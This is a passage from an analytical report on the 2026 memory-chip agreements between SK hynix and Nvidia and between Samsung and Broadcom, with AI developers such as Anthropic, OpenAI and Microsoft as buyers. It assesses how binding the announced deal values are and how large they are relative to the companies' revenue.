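Kim said that "cooperation" in the agreements meant a kind of long-term purchase contract and that Korean companies had secured definite advance orders, 송 reports. According to The Korea Herald, he added that the agreements were not investments but promises by the buyers to take the larger volumes if the Korean companies produced them. Even if he is right, the sum depends on factories that the companies still have to build or expand.

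SK Group and Nvidia, however, signed only letters of intent, and their release warned readers not to rely on it in connection with "any contract, commitment, or investment decision". Lawyers attach such warnings to many announcements, so this one proves little by itself, but it is hard to reconcile with the phrase "definite advance orders". Coverage of the ceremony was inconsistent about what was signed. Photo captions in The Korea Herald and 박 describe Chey Tae-won and Jensen Huang as signing an MOU, and 박 calls SK Telecom's document with Anthropic an MOU in the text and a letter of intent in a caption.

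The description of Samsung's $200 billion changed in a similar way from one report to the next. Samsung's press release, which appears in StorageNewsletter's *Samsung Electronics and Broadcom Expand Strategic Collaboration Across Memory and Foundry Technologies* (2026), says Samsung and Broadcom "expect" the collaboration to be worth more than $200 billion. Reuters' *Samsung Elec wins $200 billion Broadcom AI chip partnership, boosting foundry push* (Yang) similarly uses "envisaged to exceed", but the Reuters story in Tuoi Tre News says "up to $200 billion". Bloomberg's *Samsung wins $200 billion order to supply chips to Broadcom* (Kim, 2026) says Samsung had won a contract.

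"More than" suggests a minimum and "up to" a maximum, but the memorandum appears to guarantee neither. For comparison, Yang mentions a contract Samsung won in 2025 to make chips for the carmaker Tesla, worth $16.5 billion, or about a twelfth of the Broadcom figure.

Binding contracts may cover parts of the total. Amodei spoke of signed supply deals, and memory makers had been negotiating long-term agreements with many customers. Kim may also have known of confidential terms. But the public documents support a weaker claim than his, that large, well-funded buyers told two suppliers in writing roughly how much they expect to buy.

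Chey seemed to treat the Nvidia figure this way. At the summit he spoke of Nvidia's projected need for memory over five years and said he would not be surprised if Huang soon found the figures too low. A supplier would be unlikely to say that about a fixed order, though Chey was also talking up demand for his own product.

### How large the sums are

SK Group's $750 billion comes to $150 billion a year, or 199 trillion won at about 1,327 won to the dollar. SK hynix reported revenue of 104.6 trillion won for the third quarter of 2026. If it kept selling at that pace, its annual sales would be 418 trillion won, and the agreements would cover about 48% of them. If $100 billion of the total were for data centres, the share would drop to about 41%.

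Samsung's $200 billion agreement with Broadcom would bring in an average of $40 billion, or 53 trillion won, a year. That is about 9% of the revenue of Samsung's chip division, which was 147.1 trillion won in the third quarter, or 588 trillion at an annual rate. At that rate, the division would take in $200 billion in under six months. The memorandum also covers foundry work and packaging, so memory alone would account for less than 9%.

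Neither sum therefore requires the companies to sell more than they already do. SK Group's total could consist entirely of sales that SK hynix would have made anyway, to customers it already has. SK hynix would then gain more certainty about future sales, which is valuable in an industry with violent price swings, but not $750 billion of extra business.

The agreements also appear to extend well beyond HBM. SK hynix sells about $30 billion of HBM a year, based on Bernstein's third-quarter estimate. If Nvidia's part of the deal runs for five years, the period Kim gave for SK Group's total, it comes to $100 billion a year, more than three times SK hynix's current HBM sales to all customers. HBM sales could grow very quickly, but ordinary DRAM and the data centre probably account for some of the difference.

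A dollar total is a poor guide to the number of chips because memory prices move so much. At a hypothetical price of $10 a gigabyte, $150 billion buys 15 billion gigabytes. If the price halves, the same money buys 30 billion, and a customer that wants only the original 15 billion pays $75 billion. When prices fall, a contract for a fixed quantity loses value, while a contract for a fixed sum obliges the supplier to deliver more. The July announcements gave neither quantities nor prices.

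A change in prices could have a large effect, since higher prices were the main reason DRAM revenue had grown almost fivefold in a year. If the $750 billion assumed prices close to those of 2026 and prices later fell by two thirds, the same chips would bring in $250 billion. Prices could also rise further, and the total would then be too low, as Chey predicted.

Exchange rates also affect the total in won, though much less. The government converted $950 billion into 1,375 trillion won, which implies a rate of about 1,447 won to the dollar. At 1,327 won to the dollar, $950 billion is worth 1,261 trillion won, about 8% less. The won total from July is therefore not directly comparable with revenue figures from the autumn.

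It would also be a mistake to add the $950 billion to the cost of Lee's three mega-projects, because the mega-projects are mainly spending and the chip agreements are mainly expected sales. The Korea Times puts the cost of the mega-projects at over 4,000 trillion won. Some of the memory SK hynix sells to Nvidia would come from factories funded by the investment programme.

### How much was new

Much of the package had existed in some form before July. *김용범 "4700조보다 더 클 수 있다"…삼전닉스, 美 빅테크와 초대형 계약 예고* (이, 2026) reports that Kim told foreign journalists the day before the summit that long-term contracts and investments already under discussion might all be announced at once.

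The Nvidia partnership had the clearest history. At the APEC summit in October 2025, Nvidia announced plans with the Korean government and Korean companies for more than 260,000 GPUs. *英伟达与韩国SK集团达成5000亿美元合作* (郑, 2026) reports that more than 50,000 were for the government's programme, and that Samsung, SK Group and Hyundai each planned an AI data centre with over 50,000. When Huang visited Korea in June 2026, Nvidia and SK hynix signed a multi-year technology agreement covering memory for data centres, PCs and robots. The agreement was also meant to secure Nvidia's supply.

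SK Telecom and Nvidia agreed on a gigawatt-scale data centre in Korea that same month. Both parts of the July partnership built on these earlier deals. Nvidia called the July memory agreement a "follow-up measure" to the earlier one, and 임 describes the data-centre agreement as filling in the details of the June plan. *Dream factory* (Park, 2026) reported that experts had already warned against too much optimism about the June deals.

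The July summit put dollar figures on SK Group's business with Nvidia and Samsung's with Broadcom, and it gave SK Telecom priority access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. Microsoft's agreement on server memory suggests that the large cloud companies also wanted to reserve supply directly. But no published figure separates new business from sales the companies would have made anyway, so the $950 billion does not measure what the summit achieved.

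Critics in Korea made a related objection, that the government was claiming credit for the companies' work or, in a Korean idiom, putting its spoon on a table someone else had laid. Ha Joon-kyung, the presidential secretary for economic growth, rejected this three days after the summit, 문 reported. He argued that the government had brought the companies together and laid the groundwork at national level, and that the agreements would have been impossible without it.

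The critics have the better case on memory sales, since Nvidia hardly needed a president's help to find a supplier of HBM. SK hynix already supplied Nvidia, its customers were asking for more memory than it could make, and by Kim's own account the contracts were under discussion before the trip.

Ha's argument is stronger for data centres, which need permits and power. According to The Korea Herald, Amodei told Lee that "regulatory approvals are key" to building more of them in Korea and asked for help getting the approvals quickly. The government can also affect how fast Samsung and SK hynix build new chip factories, but its contribution is easiest to see in the data centres, most of which Kim left out of the $950 billion.

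### The OpenAI letters of October 2025

Samsung and SK hynix had previously signed letters of intent with OpenAI, also with President Lee present. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came to Seoul in October 2025 to arrange a supply of memory chips for Stargate, a data-centre project that OpenAI is developing with the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. DIGITIMES reported that the project might require up to $500 billion of investment by 2029.

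Those letters gave a quantity but no price, the reverse of the July announcements. OpenAI said the two companies planned to expand production, targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts a month, according to Capital Brief. A wafer start is one silicon wafer entering production. TrendForce's *OpenAI's Stargate 900k DRAM Wafers Could Hit 40% of Global Output* cites an estimate that this could be as much as 40% of the world's DRAM output, and describes the agreements as preliminary.

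The quantity was also unclear. Contrary Research quotes Kim Yong-bum, a presidential adviser, as saying at the time that OpenAI wanted to order 900,000 wafers "in 2029", without saying how many it would buy each month before then. He could have meant 900,000 a month or 900,000 over the whole year. Contrary Research estimates that in February 2026 Samsung could make about 680,000 wafers a month and SK hynix about 620,000. An order for 900,000 a month would take 69% of their combined capacity, while 900,000 over the year would be 75,000 a month, or about 6%. The monthly reading is probably right, because OpenAI gave the number as a monthly one and both chipmakers confirmed it.

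The letters did not oblige OpenAI to buy any wafers or the two companies to deliver any, as The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM With No Obligation to Buy* points out. Contract prices for DRAM still surged afterwards, and in December 2025 Micron closed Crucial, its 29-year-old consumer memory brand. The Deep Dive blames the market for treating the letters as firm orders. The letters may well have added to the rush to buy memory, but demand from other AI companies was also rising, so it is hard to say how much of the price increase was due to OpenAI.

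Some business followed, since both Korean companies supply memory for the chips OpenAI is developing. But nine months after the letters, there was no sign at the July summit that OpenAI had ordered the 900,000 wafers. Altman was on stage, but none of the agreements with a published value named OpenAI as a buyer. OpenAI was still urging SK to supply it directly, and Chey and Altman met that day to discuss working together on memory and data centres.

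Nvidia's letters of intent are more credible than OpenAI's were, even though the legal form is the same. Nvidia already buys HBM from SK hynix in volume, needs it for every accelerator it sells, and can pay for it out of current revenue. OpenAI was trying to reserve a large part of the world's memory for data centres that it and its partners had yet to finance and build. SK hynix therefore takes less risk with Nvidia, but it still has to order equipment and build factories years before it sells the chips, and under a letter of intent the buyer can still decide to buy fewer.

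## SK hynix and its agreements with Nvidia and other US buyers

Nvidia has worked with SK hynix for years, and Fortune (2026) reports that SK hynix's HBM is in almost every Nvidia processor. In June and July 2026, the two companies agreed to develop future memory together and to plan its supply over several years. Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI were also seeking memory from SK hynix, which could not make enough for its existing customers.

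### How SK hynix became Nvidia's main supplier

SK hynix began as the memory business of the Hyundai conglomerate. A worldwide glut of DRAM forced it to restructure its debts from 2001, and SK Telecom bought the creditors' remaining stake in February 2012. *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), the prospectus for SK hynix's American share sale, describes the company as the first to develop HBM with through-silicon vias and the first to mass-produce HBM3 and HBM3E. The company brought HBM3E to market in 2024 and developed HBM4 in 2025.

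Customers test and approve each maker's HBM before they buy it in volume, so a maker that passes first can sell while its rivals are still in testing. The extra production experience also helps it raise the share of stacks that work.

SK hynix benefited financially from its lead between 2023 and 2025. Revenue from its American sales subsidiaries rose from 15.4 trillion won to 66.9 trillion, or from 47% of the company's total revenue to 69%. Over the same period, the company went from a loss of 9.1 trillion won to a profit of 42.9 trillion.

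SK hynix received 23.9% of its 2025 revenue from one customer, which it does not name but which was probably Nvidia. In the first quarter of 2026, its largest customer accounted for 14.8% of revenue and its second largest for 12.4%. If the largest customer was the same in both periods, its purchases rose by about a third, from an average of 5.8 trillion won a quarter in 2025 to 7.8 trillion won, while SK hynix's total revenue more than doubled.

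SK hynix's technical lead was also narrowing. The market researcher IDC put its share of HBM revenue at 56.4% in the first quarter. But in early June, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said at the Computex trade fair in Taipei that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron had all qualified to supply HBM4 for Vera Rubin, the first time he had confirmed this, according to The Next Web.

### The June 2026 technology agreement

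On 7 June, about a week after Computex, Nvidia and SK hynix announced a multi-year technology partnership in Seoul. They will jointly develop memory for four groups of Nvidia products (NVIDIA, 2026). According to Tom's Hardware, the types of memory covered by the first part of the agreement include LPDDR5X, a low-power DRAM originally designed for phones, and flash, which keeps its contents when the power is off.

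| Nvidia product | Use | Memory covered at first |
|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin | AI supercomputers | HBM4, LPDDR5X, flash |
| Vera | General-purpose server processor | LPDDR5X |
| RTX Spark | PCs | LPDDR5X, flash |
| Jetson Thor | Robots | LPDDR5X, flash |

Only Vera Rubin uses HBM, so the agreement gives SK hynix a way to sell Nvidia more of its other products. The Vera processor is the most promising new market. *Nvidia's CEO says new Vera chip will use SK Hynix's memory chips* (Lee, 2026) describes it as Nvidia's first stand-alone processor for data centres and a competitor to Intel's Xeon and AMD's Epyc. Each Vera in a Vera Rubin system has 1.5 TB of DRAM, about five times the capacity of the eight 36 GB HBM stacks on one accelerator. Huang told reporters after dinner with SK Group chair Chey Tae-won on the day of the announcement that Nvidia was preparing for "a very, very large second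 half of the year and next year" with SK hynix.

The agreement also makes SK hynix a heavier user of Nvidia's technology. Its engineers use Nvidia's software to simulate how chips behave and how patterns print onto wafers. They are also building "digital twins", virtual copies of factories where they can test changes, such as new robot routes, without interrupting production. WinBuzzer's *Nvidia and SK hynix Deepen AI Factory Memory Pact* points out that such simulations could let SK hynix test a process change before sending real wafers through it. If the simulations work well, SK hynix could reach good yields on a new generation of memory sooner, which would help Nvidia too. The announcement did not estimate the time or money saved.

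The companies' only comments on supply were that the agreement "supports" it and should help memory keep pace with Nvidia's plans. They did not disclose prices, quantities or how much production capacity, if any, was reserved for Nvidia. The agreement was not exclusive, and Samsung continued to compete for Nvidia's HBM4 orders.

### What the July letter added

Supply became an explicit purpose seven weeks later, in the letters of intent of 24 July. According to Nvidia's announcement, the two companies planned a long-term partnership that would give Nvidia "a stable supply of next-generation AI memory", including HBM. SK hynix and Nvidia would also develop and optimise that memory together for uses ranging from training language models to robots.

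The other addition was a figure of $500 billion or more, which also covers SK Telecom's planned data centre. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and SK Group enter $500 billion AI partnership* interprets it as the value of all the business the companies expect to do over several years. If so, it probably includes SK Telecom's purchases from Nvidia, SK hynix's sales to Nvidia, and the revenue of other firms that supply cooling, power and networking.

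SK hynix's past sales are a rough check on whether the memory part is plausible. If memory accounts for $400 billion over five years, as in the earlier example, that is $80 billion a year. In the first quarter of 2026, SK hynix's largest customer bought from it at an annual rate of about $20 billion. If that customer was Nvidia, the letter would imply annual purchases four times as large by value.

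SK hynix's revenue then doubled by the third quarter, mostly because prices rose. At the third-quarter rate, $80 billion a year would be about 25% of its revenue, close to the 23.9% that its largest customer provided in 2025, so the letter does not require an unprecedented dependence on Nvidia. Reaching $80 billion a year would require prices to stay near their autumn 2026 level or Nvidia to buy many more chips, and the letter as published guarantees neither.

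By the end of October, SK hynix had settled its 2027 HBM prices with its main customers, presumably including Nvidia, and was preparing to ship Nvidia the shorter 8-layer stacks. The single-year prices and new product mix suggest that SK hynix and Nvidia are still working out the details, even if they have a long-term plan.

That would match SK hynix's usual practice. In its July prospectus, shortly before the summit, the company told investors that it and its customers typically agree on quantities and prices at the time of purchase. It also warned that key customers could reduce, delay or cancel orders.

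### What joint development changes for each side

Server makers can usually replace one company's standard DRAM modules with another's, but HBM is harder to replace because the customer has to test it together with the processor. Joint development can make the memory and processor even more dependent on each other. SK hynix is developing "custom HBM", in which the base die takes over some functions of the customer's processor. Nvidia could use the freed space on its chip for more computing, but a stack designed this way might not work with another company's accelerator.

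Nvidia benefits mainly by learning earlier what memory it can get. Its designers have to decide how many stacks to place around a processor, how fast the connections should run and how much heat the package can tolerate. If SK hynix tells them early that a taller stack will run too hot, they can change the processor while they are still designing it. Tom's Hardware also expects Nvidia to learn from the shared plans how much memory will be available in future years.

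SK hynix learns what Nvidia will need before Nvidia orders it. This helps because SK hynix's factories take a long time to build and equip. It started work on the first factory at its Yongin site in February 2025 and expects to open the first cleanroom there in early 2027. Manufacturing equipment can take more than a year to arrive when demand is high. For example, if Nvidia wanted a new kind of memory stack in 2029, SK hynix could build a production line for it if it found out in 2026, but by 2028 it would probably have to convert a line that makes something else.

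The agreement gives SK hynix a better chance of winning Nvidia's orders, but Tom's Hardware overstates this when it describes SK hynix's place in Nvidia's future products as "guaranteed demand". No quantities have been published, and Nvidia could still sell fewer accelerators than it planned or give more of the business to Samsung and Micron.

Both companies also give up some freedom. SK hynix could sell a cancelled order of standard HBM4 to another customer that had approved it, but custom stacks might have no other buyer. SK hynix also has to follow changes in Nvidia's plans, as it is doing with the move from twelve layers to eight. Nvidia would find it harder to change suppliers. SK hynix tells investors that "deep customization and integration lead to substantial switching costs" and counts this among its strengths. Nvidia has three approved suppliers of HBM4, but having three would protect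 it less if it came to rely on a base die that only SK hynix knew how to build into a stack.

During a memory shortage, Nvidia and SK hynix's dependence on each other is riskier for Nvidia. SK hynix can use spare HBM capacity to make server memory at a good profit, as it did in the first half of 2026, but Nvidia cannot ship an accelerator without HBM. In a glut, SK hynix would be at greater risk, because ordinary DRAM would no longer be a profitable alternative and Nvidia could make three suppliers compete for its orders. SK hynix therefore has good reason to seek long-term commitments while customers are still short of memory.

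### Microsoft and Amazon Web Services

Microsoft was already an important customer before the summit. Neowin's *Microsoft signs an exclusive RAM supply deal with SK Hynix* reports that SK hynix became the only supplier of HBM for Maia 200, Microsoft's second-generation accelerator for running trained AI models. Each Maia 200 has six 36 GB stacks of HBM3E, for a total of 216 GB. Windows Central's *Microsoft has reportedly scored a massive memory deal with SK Hynix* also calls SK hynix the sole supplier, based on an earlier report.

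The July agreement covers memory for ordinary servers. Kim (2026) reports in *SK Forms 1,100 Trillion Won AI Memory and Factory Alliance with NVIDIA* that SK hynix signed a medium- to long-term deal to supply Microsoft's data centres, but according to other coverage of the summit, it was only planning to pursue such supply. The two companies will also develop memory for AI workloads, test it in working servers and then try to set new standards for it. Kim's report doesn't give a price, quantity or end date.

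A new standard could help SK hynix in the short term, since it would have a finished product when other cloud companies began to order. But once a standard exists, Samsung and Micron can build to it as well. Microsoft probably wants that, because it could then buy memory suited to its servers from more than one supplier. Custom HBM, by contrast, ties the customer more closely to its supplier.

According to Techzine's *Microsoft strengthens partnership with SK Hynix for its own AI chips*, which relies on Korean media reports, Microsoft wants to depend less on Nvidia's hardware. SK hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, reportedly discussed cooperation with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at a private summit in Redmond. SK hynix is thus helping a large Nvidia customer build an alternative to Nvidia's chips while also designing memory with Nvidia.

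SK hynix can do both because its main business is memory and it sells no AI accelerators. It presents itself to investors as a "non-competing technology partner" and says it is seeking customers beyond the traditional accelerator makers, including the large cloud companies. It still has to persuade each customer that its plans will not reach a rival and that scarce memory will be shared out fairly.

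Much less is known about SK hynix's dealings with Amazon Web Services. Nam and Lee list it among the companies that expanded their partnerships with SK Group at the summit, but the disclosed terms concern SK Telecom's data centres. Amazon designs some of its own processors and its servers need a lot of memory, so it would be a natural customer for a similar long-term deal, but the published agreement is not evidence that it has signed one.

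### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's connection with the Korean chipmakers became public in May 2026, when it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Anthropic named Micron, Samsung and SK hynix as "strategic infrastructure partners" in the round and said the relationships would help it expand its computing power as fast as its customers needed. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix back Anthropic in $65B round* reports that both Korean companies took part in the funding. Anthropic's announcement did not include the amount each had invested.

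On 22 June, Micron announced a multi-year agreement to supply Anthropic with HBM, ordinary DRAM and flash storage. The Next Web's *Micron and Anthropic sign a multi-year AI memory supply deal* reports that the two companies will also design memory and storage around AI workloads, and that Micron will use Anthropic's models in its own business.

At the San Francisco summit a month later, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had also signed supply deals with Samsung and SK hynix, but he gave no details. Micron's agreement is the best available guide to what those deals might contain, though Micron announced the types of product and not the quantity or price.

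Investing in Anthropic ties SK hynix more closely to a customer but also adds risk. If Anthropic grows, SK hynix sells it more memory and its stake gains value, but a fall in AI spending could hurt both at once. SK hynix still plans more such investments. In March 2026 it set up an American company to which it intends to commit $10 billion by 2030, initially for AI architecture and software.

Anthropic may want more than finished memory from SK hynix. Chey said at the summit that Anthropic was building its own "computing power" and regularly asked about future chip availability. *Anthropic seeks SK Hynix supply for AI chips, SK chair says* (Chang, 2026) reports that Anthropic had asked SK hynix to help supply chips for an AI processor that Anthropic would produce itself. The approach covered early design planning and the purchase of key components, according to *From models to chips* (Yu,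 2026). An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had nothing new to announce and was always exploring its options, AsiaOne reported.

The supply deals did not end Anthropic's worries about memory. When it filed to go public in October, it described how far its computing capacity depended on a few, mostly East Asian, makers of chips and memory (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center*). It warned that SK hynix, Samsung and Micron might not be able to supply enough high-performance memory in time (전, 2026, *앤트로픽, 상장 앞두고 'HBM 공급 제약' 명시...SK하이닉스 등 3사 거명*). Companies must disclose serious risks to investors, so the warning does not mean that Anthropic expects a shortfall. But Amodei had spoken of signed deals with two of these suppliers three months earlier, and Micron had announced a deal of its own. Evidently none of the three agreements was firm or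 large enough for Anthropic to leave the risk out.

OpenAI's interest is known mainly from Chey, who told the audience in San Francisco that OpenAI would need enormous computing power over the coming years and had urged SK to supply it with chips directly. SK hynix already provides memory for the accelerators OpenAI is developing, so "directly" probably refers to who places the order and holds the contract. Chey did not say whether SK had agreed.

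### Why AI developers now seek memory themselves

Until recently, AI developers had little reason to talk to memory makers. Nvidia bought the HBM and built it into accelerators, cloud companies bought the accelerators, and developers rented time on them. Anthropic still gets much of its computing power this way. In May it listed agreements for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity with Amazon and 5 gigawatts with Google and Broadcom, as well as access to GPUs at two SpaceX data centres.

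The shortage has made this arrangement riskier. SK hynix says in its prospectus that it may have to choose which customers, products and markets get its limited output. A developer without its own contract depends on how much memory its cloud provider or chip designer can obtain. TrendForce's *South Korea Announces US$950 Billion AI Semiconductor Cooperation* (2026) counts HBM, server DRAM and advanced packaging among the main limits on the construction of AI data centres.

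Developers that design their own chips have a further reason, because they have to arrange the HBM themselves or through a partner such as Broadcom, while companies that buy Nvidia accelerators get it included. The choice of memory also affects running costs. When the Micron agreement was announced, Anthropic's head of computing, Tom Brown, called memory and storage "central to how efficiently we can train and serve Claude", Reuters reported.

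A developer that buys memory directly takes on the risk that prices will fall after it has agreed to buy, which its cloud provider would otherwise carry. It also needs someone to make the processors and join them to the memory, because HBM is useless on its own. Direct supply therefore makes most sense for a developer that already has a chip design and a factory to produce it, or expects to have them soon.

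Direct requests from developers make it harder for SK hynix to measure demand. If a developer needs 10,000 accelerators with eight memory stacks each, it might ask SK hynix to reserve 80,000 stacks, while the company designing the accelerators asks for the same 80,000. SK hynix would then have requests for 160,000 stacks, but only 80,000 would go into machines.

SK hynix's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 10 July, after a sale that raised $26.5 billion. That day, Chey told CNBC that the company planned to double its production capacity within five years and that every customer still replied, "we need more". Two weeks later, at the summit, he described Nvidia's and Broadcom's needs in similar terms. His statements about demand are open to doubt because Nvidia, Broadcom, Anthropic and OpenAI may all be describing some of the same future data centres. He was also speaking as the chair of a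 group that had just sold shares on the strength of that demand.

SK hynix warns investors that customers who fear a shortage may order early, then cancel or delay when they have enough. In October it said that customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply. Nothing suggests that every request was made twice, which would have left real demand only slightly above supply. The prices customers paid in 2026 are strong evidence of a real shortage, but weaker evidence of how much memory they will want in 2030.

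## Samsung Electronics and Broadcom: memory, chip manufacturing and packaging from one supplier

A developer that designs its own accelerator needs a foundry to make the processor, a supplier of HBM, and a factory that can join the two in one package. Samsung Electronics provides all three. Its July memorandum with Broadcom, which the two companies expect to be worth more than $200 billion by 2030, is its largest attempt to sell them together. By July, Samsung had recovered from a slump in HBM, but its foundry was still small and probably still losing money, so the foundry is the main source of doubt about the plan.

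### Why AI companies buy custom chips

Broadcom designs accelerators to order for companies such as Google and Meta. The customer decides what the chip should do, and Broadcom turns that into a layout a factory can produce. The Next Web's *Samsung signs a $200 billion chip deal with Broadcom* reports that these customers want chips suited to their own workloads, and that in April Meta extended its partnership with Broadcom through 2029. Broadcom has so far relied on Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest foundry, to make its most advanced chips.

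Nvidia's GPUs have to run almost any model for almost any buyer. A company that runs a few kinds of model on hundreds of thousands of chips can use a custom chip that leaves out the circuits it does not need and uses the space and power for those it does. The company also avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin and gains a second source of chips when Nvidia cannot deliver enough.

These savings have to cover the cost of designing the chip, which is the same for one chip as for a million. Suppose the design and its software cost $500 million, and each chip is $5,000 cheaper than the GPU it replaces. The project breaks even at 100,000 chips and saves $4.5 billion at a million, so custom chips make sense only for very large buyers. Even these buyers rarely rely on one source. In February 2026 Meta agreed to buy up to $60 billion of chips over five years from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, according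 to Yang in *Samsung Elec and AMD sign MoU on AI memory, explore foundry partnership*.

### What the memorandum covers

According to Samsung's press release, Samsung and Broadcom "plan to pursue" cooperation on supplying memory, including HBM, for Broadcom's next generation of AI accelerators.

The foundry part covers Broadcom products made with Samsung's 2-nanometre process and its successors. "2-nanometre" is the name of a generation of manufacturing technology and no longer refers to the size of any part of the chip. Each new generation fits more transistors into the same area and uses less power for the same work. The only products the companies named for this part were "Wireless Broadband Communications (WBC) solutions", which are chips for wireless connections.

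Packaging is the least definite of the three areas, since the companies only expect their cooperation to extend to it. They mentioned two methods for AI and networking chips, 2.5D and 2.3D packaging. In a 2.5D package, the processor and the HBM stacks sit side by side on a thin slice of silicon, called an interposer, whose very fine wiring connects them. A 2.3D package usually replaces the silicon with an organic material, which is cheaper but cannot carry such fine wires.

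The companies linked Samsung's memory to Broadcom's accelerators but did not name any accelerator that Samsung would manufacture. The Next Web goes further, describing the memory, manufacturing and packaging as all serving Broadcom's AI accelerators. The memorandum would still be accurate if TSMC continued to make and package Broadcom's AI processors, with Samsung supplying their HBM and manufacturing only Broadcom's wireless chips.

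Samsung's accounts also suggest that most of the $200 billion is for memory. In the third quarter of 2026, memory brought in 140.7 trillion won of the chip division's 147.1 trillion won revenue, 권 reports. That leaves 6.4 trillion won, about $4.8 billion, for the foundry and for System LSI, the unit that designs Samsung's own phone processors. At that rate, the two units sell about $19 billion a year to all their customers. If half of the $200 billion were for foundry work and packaging, Broadcom alone would have to buy $20 billion a year. Even a fifth would mean $8 billion a year, or about 40% of the two units' current sales.

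The legal commitment is also limited. The day after the summit, 조 (2026) reported in *삼성전자, 美브로드컴과 '5년간 2천억불 규모' 메모리·파운드리 협력* that Samsung had entered talks with Broadcom about memory and foundry contracts.

### One accelerator from design to finished package

An accelerator for Anthropic would be the first known test of the whole combination, though neither Samsung nor Anthropic has confirmed the project. In early July, *앤스로픽, 삼성전자 2나노 검토…AI 칩 생산 논의* (박, 2026) relayed a report by The Information that the two companies were in early talks about a 2-nanometre chip. By October the reports were more detailed. Design & Reuse's *Samsung Foundry to Manufacture Anthropic AI ASIC on 2 nm Node* reports that Broadcom is designing the chip and that the first run would be about 200,000 units. Each would perform around 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, draw 1,300 watts and have 192 or 288 GB of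 HBM3E. HardverFokusz.hu's *Samsung 2nm-es chippel erősít az Anthropic* (2026) adds that Samsung would make the chip in South Korea and use I-Cube, its 2.5D packaging.

Broadcom has to lay out the processor according to Samsung's design rules, which determine, for example, how close together wires can be. TSMC has different rules, so engineers would have to redo much of the work if Anthropic switched to TSMC after the layout was finished.

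Samsung then prints the processors on silicon wafers. Suppose each wafer has room for 60. If 70% of them work, a wafer yields 42 good processors and the first run takes about 4,800 wafers. If only 40% work, it takes about 8,300 and occupies the factory for longer. Anthropic bears the cost of the defective processors if it pays by the wafer, and Samsung bears it if Anthropic pays only for those that work.

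Samsung's memory factories would make the HBM. The reported capacities, 192 and 288 GB, match eight stacks of 8 or 12 layers each, so the first run would probably need 1.6 million stacks.

In the last step, Samsung mounts the processor and the eight memory stacks on the interposer and tests the result. Mistakes are most expensive here because one bad joint can ruin the processor and all eight stacks. At assumed round prices of $20,000 a wafer and $10 a gigabyte of memory, a working processor costs about $480 and 288 GB of memory costs $2,880. Each failed package then wastes about $3,360, most of it memory.

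When three companies share the work on a defective product, they have to find out whose part or process was at fault before they can settle who pays. A single supplier bears the loss itself and has all the test results. Samsung can also reserve wafers, memory and packaging for the same month, and its engineers can exchange details about heat and wiring that separate companies might keep from each other. Its packaging lines also give Broadcom's customers an alternative to TSMC's.

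The drawback is that the whole project can go only as fast as Samsung's slowest step. If the 2-nanometre line is late, good memory and spare packaging capacity do not help. Samsung could sell the standard HBM stacks to someone else in the meantime, but Anthropic would have a design that only Samsung can make. Anthropic would also be in a weak position in the next price negotiation with Samsung.

Anthropic can limit the risk by starting small and by also approving HBM from SK hynix or Micron. Design & Reuse interprets the 200,000 chips as a trial, since custom-chip projects usually involve millions of chips. Anthropic would also have to develop its own networking, racks, power supply and cooling, which come ready-made with Nvidia's systems.

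### How Samsung recovered in HBM

Samsung could hardly have offered this combination in early 2025, because its HBM was not good enough. SK hynix had brought HBM3E to market in 2024. Samsung did not announce until 30 October 2025 that it was supplying HBM3E to major customers such as Nvidia, which ended doubts about whether it would pass their quality tests, according to Financial News' *Thank You, Memory" Samsung Electronics Achieves Highest-Ever Quarterly Revenue* (2025). Because of the delay, Samsung missed more than a year of sales at the top of the market. By the time of the announcement, it had also sent samples of the next generation, HBM4, to every customer that had asked for them, TrendForce reported, so it could still be on time with that generation.

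Samsung took a considerable technical risk with HBM4. The stacks it began to mass-produce in February 2026 combine DRAM made on its newest process, 1c, with a base die made in its own foundry on a 4-nanometre process. Trouble with either could have delayed the product. Samsung was still the first to mass-produce HBM4, according to AMD's release (2026).

SK hynix's own trouble with HBM4 tests gave Samsung a chance to gain market share. In March, Yang cited Counterpoint figures showing Samsung with 22% of the HBM market and SK hynix with 57%. By the second quarter, Samsung had 33% and SK hynix had 50%.

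Samsung's HBM4 revenue more than tripled from the second quarter to the third and made up about 60% of its HBM sales. The company told investors in October that it had sold all its HBM output for 2027 at the prices it wanted, and that customers kept asking for more. It also said that the 4-nanometre base die, though still early in mass production, had reached one of the best yields in its foundry's history.

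Samsung also moved quickly on HBM4E. It shipped samples in May, a month before SK hynix and in line with its plan to ship in the second quarter (S&P Global, 2026). In July, *Samsung's HBM4E yield tops 70%, sharpening AI memory race* (Chen, 2026) reported that internal tests showed a "reliability yield" of more than 70%. That probably means the share of stacks that passed endurance tests, which is not the same as the share of good stacks in mass production.

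In October the Korean newspaper Hankyung reported that Samsung's 12-layer HBM4E had passed Nvidia's tests at the end of September. HardverFokusz.hu's *NVIDIA-minősítést kapott a Samsung HBM4E memóriája* (2026) lists a capacity of 48 GB and a speed of 14 gigabits a second per connection, or 3.6 TB a second for the stack. Samsung had not confirmed the result. Approval allows Nvidia to buy the memory but does not oblige it to, and *Samsung HBM4E prošao NVIDIA kvalifikaciju za AI GPU* (2026) notes that the report covers only the tests, not a contract or quantity.

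In August, Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung faces tougher HBM4E test after HBM4 comeback* that the head of Samsung's chip business had also cautioned executives against treating the success of HBM4 as proof of a complete recovery. HBM4E will be harder to mass-produce.

An October report also weakens the case for a single supplier. According to Shaik (2026), in *Samsung may use rival TSMC for Nvidia's custom HBM4E base dies*, Nvidia wants a custom version of HBM4E, and Samsung has agreed to have TSMC make the base dies for it on a 3-nanometre process. The base die is where Samsung's memory and foundry businesses fit together most naturally. If the report is right, the largest buyer of HBM wanted Samsung's memory but preferred TSMC for the logic underneath it. However, Nvidia may have wanted one base-die design that works with memory from several makers, in which case its choice is weaker evidence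 about the quality of Samsung's foundry.

### Using memory to win foundry orders

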